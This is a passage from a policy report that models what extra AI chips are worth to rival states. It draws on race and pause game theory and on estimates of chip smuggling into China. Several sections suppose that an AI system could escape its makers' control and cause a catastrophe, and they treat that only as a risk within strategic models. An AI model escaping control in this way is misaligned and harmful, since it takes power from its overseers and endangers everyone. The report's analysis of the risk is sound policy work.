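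These prices are probably too high to pay for chips alone. In Sytsma's ranges, a hardware gap halves on its own in about two to seven years, so the advantage lasts only if the state uses it to develop better AI or raise its income in the meantime.

The $10 trillion prize doesn't come from the RAND model either. A follower doesn't necessarily become poorer when its rival becomes 100 times richer, and the model leaves out trade in AI products, which might benefit both. A government that cares only about its citizens' income could believe in a decisive economic advantage and still think the prize is small. A government that worries about what such a rich rival could buy, including weapons, would value the prize much more highly.

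### The assumptions that matter most

The main model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. If one country has AI labour worth 100 times its human workforce and another has 10 times, the first has about nine times as much effective labour. A decisive advantage remains possible in an appendix that relaxes this assumption, but the appendix covers only cases in which people and AI are still fairly good substitutes. If work needs both, the supply of people limits how much AI can add. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that neither can easily replace the other, the same formula gives the first country only about 9% more effective labour. Deploying more AI could not then produce an income gap close to 100-fold.

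Holding the model's parameters constant also produces implausible results over long periods. With λ₁ = 0.5 and no other feedback, a technology gap of 0.25, which makes the leader's AI about 28% better, would grow in ten years to a ratio of more than 10,000 trillion to one. Sytsma acknowledges that followers may catch up faster when they are further behind, which would keep the gap finite, though very large. Even so, the model is more useful for showing which leads would grow than for predicting how large they would become.

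Finally, the model assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. This assumption is least certain when AI is rapidly improving itself, and 96% of the DEA-100s came from runs with a positive λ₁.

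## What winning is worth if AI may escape control

A state that wins the AI contest benefits only if it can control the AI it won with. If it can't, it may lose everything, along with everybody else. Fear of that outcome can raise or lower the price a state would pay for extra chips, or even make it negative, depending on what the state expects its rival to do.

### How the case for racing undermines itself

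In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

The leading state's AI project could start a war if a rival attacked its data centres before the project succeeded. The rival might hold off if it still hoped to win, but a race that close would leave the leader no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve this problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to attack.

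The leader could also lose control of its AI. To overwhelm every army and every competing AI system, the AI would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A system able to defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous to its maker if it escaped control.

Even an obedient superintelligence would let whoever commands it overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters. Winning is therefore worth less to a democracy that races to stay free. It might be worth more to the few officials who expect to command the superintelligence, and they may be the ones who decide what to spend on chips.

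Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is still rational. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. If defeat and loss of control are equally bad, building is the safer choice. Holding back becomes safer if the United States puts the chance of China building one below 10%, which a verified agreement might achieve. They therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

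### When each state would rather pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe has to be before states prefer to pause. If the winner's AI stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − A, where A is the winner's advantage, so at A = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner's AI escapes control, both states get −C.

Each state either races or pauses. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk. If both states pause, one of them still wins, so each keeps its chance of winning.

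If both states behave alike, the leader's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ))

and the follower has the remaining chance. The gap is the leader's advantage in capability. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula somebody always wins, so σ really measures how much luck matters. If the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two states' compute, this is the earlier contest formula with a sharpness of 1/σ. Their main case, σ = 0.1, is therefore a very sharp contest, with r = 10.

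A state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if

C ≥ (A / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

It should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85 × A / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

In both formulas, p is the deciding state's chance of winning. With A = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for two equal states are 1.59 and 8.86. The table shows what happens at several values of C, with Roussel and colleagues' names for the four possible "worlds".

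| C | Equal states | Leader has 14% more compute | Leader has 22% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (preemption) | Both race (preemption) | Both race (preemption) |
| 2 | Both pause or both race (trust) | Both race (preemption) | Leader pauses, follower races (subversion) |
| 4 | Both pause or both race (trust) | Both pause (safe harmony) | Both pause (safe harmony) |
| 10 | Both pause (safe harmony) | Both pause (safe harmony) | Both pause (safe harmony) |

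Racing is most tempting when the two sides are close, because that is when it most improves a state's chance of winning. A state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance from 50% to 82%. A leader with 22% more compute already has an 88% chance, and racing would raise it only to 97%.

If the leader pauses, the follower in that contest can more than triple its chance of winning by racing, from 12% to 38%. It also takes on less risk than the leader would by racing. Its AI can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so the overall risk is less than 6%. Suppose a safe win is worth $10 trillion, a safe loss is worth nothing, and a catastrophe costs $20 trillion, so C = 2. Racing is then worth $2.1 trillion to the follower, and pausing is worth $1.2 trillion. Even if the follower races, the leader does better by pausing, which is worth $5.1 trillion, than by racing, which is worth $4.5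 trillion, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add a danger from its own AI.

A small lead can be worse than none. At C = 2, equal states could agree to pause, but if one state leads by 14%, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause while the follower races.

Several changes make pausing more attractive. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for equal states fall to 0.81 and 5.9. If luck matters twice as much, at σ = 0.2, they fall to 0.76 and 2.2.

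The 15% risk is a judgment based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those figures don't show how much of the danger a pause would remove, and the assumption that a pause would remove all of it favours pausing.

Roussel and colleagues also think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI safety institutes that followed, and Joe Biden's order that developers share their safety tests. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. C is also measured relative to the value of winning, so if talk of a race makes victory seem more valuable, C falls even if nobody becomes less afraid of a catastrophe.

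### What happens if one side holds back

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether the description fits depends largely on what a state expects to happen if it holds back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, accept the description only under certain conditions. Two equal countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and if either accelerates, both bear an expected catastrophe cost c. Let x be the chance that a careful country still beats an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if

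(0.5 − x) × (first mover's payoff − second mover's payoff) > c

Suppose the payoffs differ by $10 trillion and x is 30%. A country that accelerates alone then gains $2 trillion, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is $1 trillion. If the shared cost is $3 trillion, the race is a coordination game, in which each country prefers to be careful if it expects the other to be.

In either case, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too, because in this model a second racer does not add to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer could make a catastrophe more likely, which would change the game's payoffs. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries sabotage each other. Root finds that adding cumulative risks of catastrophe could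 likewise create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the payoff from being the only side to build superintelligence. That side gambles between victory and ruin, whereas nothing happens if neither side builds it. If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, the gamble is worse than neither side building it when the chance of losing control is above 10%. The threshold is 1% if ruin is 99 times as bad, and 50% if ruin is as bad as victory is good.

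If losing the race is worse, these limits don't change, but a state has to trust its rival more before it holds back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 15% and ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good. In the post's model, where losing is as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to do the same. If losing were twice as bad, the threshold would be 72%.

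Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes the payoff from waiting. Tan assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy superintelligence instead, with the same danger to both. The expected harm from catastrophe is then the same whether the state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the decision.

Suppose an AI costs $1 trillion to deploy and has an 85% chance of staying under control. If it does, it is worth $10 trillion, and if it doesn't, the catastrophe costs each side $100 trillion. A state that deploys first loses $7.5 trillion on average, but it would lose $15 trillion on average if it let its rival deploy, so it deploys. It would do the same for any AI worth more than about $1.2 trillion, although deployment has a positive expected value only above $18.8 trillion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region", and it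 grows with the cost of the catastrophe.

The result depends on the state being sure that its rival will deploy. If the rival might not deploy, the expected cost of waiting in this example is $15 trillion times the chance that it does, so deploying first is better only if that chance is above 50%. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the chance would have to be above 95%, so a larger catastrophe does deter a state that has some doubt about its rival.

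Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. In Abraham and colleagues' scenario, countries choose before the race begins, while in Tan's they are already racing. What a state can observe matters at least as much as timing. A state that can see its rival holding back faces the choice Abraham and colleagues describe, while a state that assumes its rival's secret programme is close to finishing faces the one Tan describes.

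### How much the contest speeds companies up

Gan models three companies competing to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies hurry both because of the contest and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and the model separates these two effects. When the companies race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed one rule on research spending, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

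On average, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, it accounts for 44%. Both starting figures are illustrative, so the model supports only the broader conclusion that competition can explain a large part of the haste.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will slow anyone down. The president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model each company gains as much as before from going faster.

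The audits could still make AI safer, though Gan doesn't model how well they would work. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the lower danger by racing faster. So a foreign government that expects the accord to slow American companies down would probably be mistaken.

### What extra chips are worth to a state that fears AI

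In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the value of a higher chance of winning depends on how careful each side is. The next table shows this for the 200,000 extra chips from the worked example, which raise the chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points against an equal rival when r = 1. Every row assumes that same increase, a $10 trillion prize and a loser who gets nothing.

| Behaviour | Catastrophe costs $20 trillion | Catastrophe costs $100 trillion |
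|---|---|---|
| Both pause | $238 billion | $238 billion |
| Both race | $202 billion | $202 billion |
| State pauses, rival races | $310 billion | $595 billion |
| State races, rival pauses | $131 billion | −$155 billion |

If both sides race, fear of catastrophe barely lowers the price a state will pay for extra chips, because they only change whose AI might escape. If only the rival is reckless, the chips are worth more to the state than the prize alone would justify, because each percentage point they add to its chance of winning comes off the chance that the rival wins with a dangerous AI. If only the state is reckless, a severe enough catastrophe makes the chips worse than useless to it.

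A state that believes its AI is safer than its rival's has this reason to pay extra, even if it is wrong. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety. If a catastrophe costs $100 trillion and a state thinks its AI is five percentage points less likely to cause one, winning is worth an extra $5 trillion to it. That adds about $119 billion to the value of the 200,000 chips. At most one side can be right that its AI is safer, but both can believe it and pay more for chips as a result.

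The table also leaves out the possibility that extra chips make a catastrophe more likely overall, for instance by leaving less time for safety research. When both sides race and a catastrophe costs $20 trillion, each added percentage point of risk costs the state about $250 billion, so an increase of 0.8 points would cancel the chips' whole value.

The state could instead use the 200,000 extra chips for safety research. If it already has 2 million chips and uses 5% of their time for safety, as the companies in Gan's model do, this would triple its safety effort. Under the returns Gan assumes, safety knowledge would grow about 37% faster, and after a year the remaining danger would be about a third lower than otherwise. If that reduced the risk from the state's own AI from 15% to 10.5%, the reduction would be worth about $670 billion, more than three times the value of using the same chips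 to raise its chance of winning.

Nobody has measured these returns, and safety research may be limited more by ideas and people than by chips. A state that believed the figures would also have already moved some of its chips from racing to safety, which would lower the value of adding more. But a state's fear of losing control doesn't by itself mean it has little use for unlocked compute.

Extra compute can leave the follower worse off if the leader reacts to it. In the earlier example, where the leader has 22% more compute, C = 2 and σ = 0.1, the leader pauses and the follower races, which is worth $2.1 trillion to the follower. If the follower secretly unlocks 10% more compute, its position improves to $3.4 trillion. But if the leader finds out, it sees that its lead has halved and starts racing too. The follower's chance of winning then drops from 38% to about 26% despite the extra compute.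 It also faces a 15% chance of catastrophe whoever wins, and its position falls to −$0.8 trillion. The follower should therefore not unlock the extra compute if it thinks the leader is more than about 31% likely to notice.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a similar gamble between two countries that have agreed to pause and to pay for monitoring. In an illustrative case, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and escapes detection, and 1.0 if its rival catches it and the race resumes. A country gains by cheating only if its chance of being caught in time is below 32%. This figure is close to 31% by coincidence, since the two models use different assumptions.

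Extra compute can also prevent such an agreement. A country that stops work needs time to respond if the other cheats. In this case, the pause is worth the cost of monitoring only if a cheating follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. A follower that starts six months behind with less compute than the leader would need 12 months. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, so the two countries would race.

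## Smuggled and rented chips as evidence of what compute is worth to China

So far, this report has derived every price for extra compute from an assumed belief. Chinese companies have also paid smugglers and data centres abroad for computing power that the United States tries to keep from them. These payments are useful evidence of revealed valuation, which is how much an actor's spending and refusals imply it values something, whatever it says. But most of the buyers are companies rather than the state, and the price of a smuggled chip depends on how hard it is to smuggle as well as on demand.

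### How many chips smugglers brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of the compute in China at the time and roughly as much as the American AI company xAI had. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute.

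A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. At the supply end, it collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it by much more to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that journalists and authorities detect about a quarter of all diverted compute, a guess influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

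The detection rate is the weakest input to the smuggling estimate. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence isn't strong enough to choose confidently between the two.

Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China, and more broadly that most of the front company's orders went there. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China.

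These cases may also be connected. Epoch AI lists a smaller case, involving about 5,600 chips, in which Singapore charged a businessman with fraud over a shipment of servers. The Wall Street Journal has since reported that he took part in Megaspeed's major business decisions, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). The charges don't name Megaspeed.

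Epoch AI also estimated the trade from the dealers' end, by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock the chips. Epoch AI put the 2024 total between 38 and 150, and assumed that a typical dealer sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, while buyers arrange the rest themselves. This method gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

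A few large dealers can change that result greatly. The Financial Times reported that one sold almost $400 million of chips in a few months of 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export rules.

Epoch AI averaged its two simulations to get the final estimate, which has a narrower range than either one. The narrower range would be justified if the errors in the two simulations were unrelated, but some of the same chips probably appear in both.

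Two other estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled small shell companies that buy from resellers, and larger front companies that operate as cloud providers and send on part of what they import. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but warned that the sellers' figures were probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own simulation for 2025.

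| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 |
| In 2025 | | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The two figures from CNAS differ because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as an H100, while Epoch AI's conversion accounts for some being older, slower A100s. With Epoch AI's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips in 2025.

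The three estimates overlap, but the overlap is weak confirmation because they share inputs. Epoch AI, for example, took its range for sales per dealer from CNAS. The estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro case became public, and another case of that size could easily change it again.

### What buyers paid

Only a few of the cases include both the manufacturer's price and the price in China. In one, about 2,000 chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer sold for $103 million, or 2.1 times as much. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, or 1.3 times as much.

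The buyers paid almost the same price per chip, about $51,500 in the first case and $47,900 in the second. The premiums differ mainly because the manufacturer's price works out at $25,000 a chip in the first case and $37,500 in the second. A third buyer paid $120 million for 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each. According to Epoch AI, this buyer was a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and the order was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia.

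If buyers paid $50,000 for each of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, they spent about $23 billion in two years. At $30,000 each, the same chips would have cost about $9 billion less.

The premium also had to cover the smugglers' costs and risks, which were low. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the US export control agency had an enforcement budget of $55 million a year. When smuggling is this easy and many dealers compete, the price can stay close to the manufacturer's even if buyers would pay much more.

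Prices rose sharply in 2026. *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing about chip resellers, gives Shenzhen prices for a server containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The server costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States. *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026), which relays a Financial Times report, gives earlier prices. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) give prices for November. The conversions assume seven yuan to the dollar.

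| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | Multiple of $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About December 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.57 million) | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1 million) | 1.4–1.8 |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.1 |
| September 2026 | More than 15 million yuan ($2.1 million) | 3.9 |
| October 10, 2026 | More than 17 million yuan ($2.4 million) | 4.4 |
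| November 9, 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| November 26, 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |

Most of the increase came before the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad in mid-November. Epoch AI had noted in April that the authorities had recently disrupted several large smuggling operations, which may have reduced supply. Demand for AI compute was also growing, and prices alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

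These are mostly asking prices, and many of the people quoting them have no servers. Caijing followed a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August and went to a hotel where the owners of some B300s were supposedly staying. The broker found 40 or 50 people there, all of them middlemen, and after two months in the city had not completed a sale. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had joined the trade. By early December, the quoted price was still $3 million, but resellers said they had run out of B300s and buyers had to settle for older chips, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

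### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. For instance, a data centre in Malaysia could buy them legally and rent them to a customer who logs in from Shenzhen. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that American export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", which was broadly true until the November rule.

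ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Remote access makes up 36% of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million total for China, more than any other source.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented or owned abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
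| Smuggled | 452,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, but that estimate leaves out chips abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for those chips would lower the share to about 23%.

The figure for compute abroad is the least certain in the table. ChinaTalk added up ranges for known projects and then allowed for undiscovered ones. The least certain of the known projects is a cluster in Malaysia that Oracle and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, are building. ChinaTalk also asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their compute serves companies based in China, but none gave a figure.

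It is also unclear what Chinese companies can do with these chips. According to ChinaTalk, communication delays prevent them from using this compute for large-scale training. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article and suggests that Chinese rules against sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about a single large data centre, because chips that train a model together exchange data mainly with each other rather than with the customer in China. Delays would matter more if one training run had to use chips in several places.

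Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up whose recent models have put pressure on American rivals, has probably used chips abroad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that it had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. But he was accusing a competitor of American companies, and there is no public figure for how many chips Moonshot used there or what it paid. Moonshot may depend heavily on compute abroad, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

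方 reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, or about $63,000 a year. If a B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, as ChinaTalk says of the similar B200, renting the 200,000 H100-equivalents in the worked example would cost about $5 billion a year, while buying them at the American factory price would cost $5.5 billion. A state that needed the compute for only six months would therefore spend less by renting, but over four years renting would cost several times as much as buying unless rents fell.

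This option became harder to use in late 2026. Downing reports that Nvidia had required 51% of its overseas cloud partners' customers to be non-Chinese. After the American government announced its own restrictions, sellers offered thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres serving Chinese companies (CNBC, cited in Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Data centres in Asia also looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). Within about two weeks, the rent for a B300 had risen by almost 10% in China, while in the United States it was 7% lower than in October.

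Chinese companies had no obvious reason to value a B300 more at the end of November than at the beginning. The price in China most likely rose because they lost access to other chips. Someone looking only at the price could easily have mistaken the increase for a stronger belief in the importance of AI.

Rents have not always been higher in China. In September 2024, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent there than in the United States, according to CNAS. By then, the export controls were in force and American politicians were talking about a race.

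### From a company's price to a state's valuation

The price a buyer pays for a chip is only a lower limit on what the chip is worth to them. The next table compares prices in China with the value of an extra chip under different beliefs in the worked example. The late 2026 price assumes a $3 million server with eight B300s, which together are about 20 H100-equivalents.

| Belief or observed price | Dollars per H100-equivalent |
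|---|---|
| Normal technology, chips freely available | 30,000 |
| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 4, rival five times larger | 37,000 |
| Normal technology, state has a quarter to half of the chips it wants | 42,000–59,000 |
| **Smuggled H100s in the reported cases** | **about 50,000** |
| **Smuggled B300s in late 2026** | **about 150,000** |
| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 1, rival five times larger | 685,000 |
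| $10 trillion prize, sharpness 4, equal rival | 4,700,000 |

The $50,000 price is what one would expect if China saw AI as a normal technology and couldn't buy all the chips it wanted. But a government that valued each chip at $4.7 million would also have paid $50,000 if that was what smugglers charged, so the modest premium doesn't prove that the Chinese state's valuation was modest.

The number of chips sold is more informative. A government that valued chips at millions of dollars each should have kept buying until smugglers had none left or the price rose sharply. But an appliance maker could still buy 2,400 at $50,000 each, which is some evidence that the Chinese state did not yet see extra chips as decisive.

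The Chinese government may have had other reasons not to outbid companies for chips. It may have expected to take over the companies' chips in an emergency, or worried that buying on a huge scale would provoke a crackdown. Smuggled chips are also less useful for large clusters because Nvidia won't repair them, so the government might have preferred to spend the money on its own chip industry.

The higher prices of late 2026 are harder to explain by ordinary commercial use. At American rents, a server with eight B300s would bring in about $504,000 a year if customers used it all the time. A buyer who paid the American price of $550,000 would earn it back in 13 months, but one who paid $3 million would need six years, which is longer than the server is likely to stay competitive. A buyer at that price must expect much higher rents in China, have an urgent use for the server, or hope to resell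 it.

It would still be a mistake to multiply this price by 200,000 and conclude that 200,000 H100-equivalents are worth $30 billion to China, because the price more plausibly reflects a few buyers who badly needed a few servers. In the earlier example of the normal-technology view, where benefits grow with the square root of the number of chips, a state with 2 million chips would value one more at $150,000 only if it would buy 50 million at $30,000 each. That is two and a half times the 20 million that leading chip designers had produced in total, according to the Epoch AI figure that ChinaTalk cites.

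China's largest technology companies seem unwilling to pay such prices for all the compute they need. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips. This shift is also evidence about what compute is worth to them, though Beijing's limits on imports encourage it too.

The price of smuggled chips matters to the designer of a governed chip, even if it is weak evidence of the state's beliefs, because the state could buy smuggled chips instead of attacking governed ones. If the state with 100,000 governed H100s could get the same compute from smugglers for $50,000 a chip, it would spend at most $5 billion on an attack. At $150,000 a chip, the limit from smuggling would be $15 billion. Better enforcement against smuggling and remote access can therefore make an attack on governed chips more attractive, unless the state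 has a cheaper substitute, such as Chinese chips.

### The Ministry of State Security's campaign

The Chinese state has also played a direct part in smuggling, according to a New York Times report of November 21, 2026, which the news agency PTI summarised in *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (Nagaland Post, 2026). The report says the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has worked for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country. It also gathers intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. The newspaper's sources are current and former security officials from Asia, Europe and the United States.

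The account fits Chen's public statements. In April he called for a stronger struggle against technological blockades and for progress in AI, according to a Communist Party journal that the newspaper cites. But the details of the smuggling come from unnamed officials, some of whom work for governments that want to justify their export controls.

The report appeared during a related scandal. American officials allege that a Chinese businesswoman, a former managing director of Megaspeed, worked with the ministry to spy on Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and former chief executive. China has rejected the allegations as "pure fabrication".

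A working group that answers to the minister is good evidence that the state prioritizes chips, but weaker evidence of why. A government whose companies can't buy the chips they need would want such a group whichever view of AI it held.

This priority also cannot be converted into a sum of money. The ministry's work is part of a wider effort under the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi Jinping set up in 2023. The commission's budget and plans are not public, according to *NYT*, a summary of the same report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

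A New York Times report of the previous day found that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had passed through companies linked to the businesswoman's family or business associates. This is the closest thing to a public figure for state spending on smuggled chips. The money paid for technology projects, including data centres that received Nvidia chips, but the available research didn't show whether the Chinese military had used their computing power. Even if all $3.6 billion had gone on smuggled chips at $50,000 each, it would have bought 72,000, or about 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate. The amount spent on chips must have been smaller, since the funding also covered other things, but the state could have paid for more chips through companies that nobody has investigated.

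The ministry's help also makes the price of smuggled chips harder to interpret. If intelligence officers find suppliers and arrange safe routes, more chips reach the market and dealers have to charge less. The premiums in the early cases could therefore have been modest partly because the state wanted the chips very much and helped smugglers get them.

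## Governments that refuse or sell the chips they call decisive

The Chinese government kept out chips that its companies could have bought legally, while its intelligence officers reportedly helped smugglers bring in similar Nvidia chips. The American government, whose leaders talk about winning an AI race, had agreed to allow the legal sales in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Both policies would be strange for a government that expected compute to soon determine who dominates the world.

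### What Washington allowed

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The H20, which Nvidia made to comply with the rules, has plenty of fast memory but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H100. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to take 15% of the revenue. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory, in return for 25% of the revenue.

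Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has considered each H200 application separately instead of presuming that it will refuse. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes some of the conditions, including that the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remain off limits.

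Nobody outside the government knew how many licences this produced until November 19, 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, published the figures. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and Commerce had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), says the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and the Pentagon lists all of them as alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some recipients to the list only after Commerce had approved their licences,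 according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

### What Beijing kept out

The first chip Beijing turned away was Nvidia's H20. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security flaws that could let outsiders track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended that October. Reuters had reported in July that Nvidia held 600,000 to 700,000 H20s and had ordered 300,000 more. But the H20 is so slow that all the chips in stock and on order would have added only about 140,000 H100-equivalents.

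China gave up much more compute by refusing the H200. By May 2026 Washington had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, but none had received any chips. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export control agency, told Congress that "very few" H200s had shipped to China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

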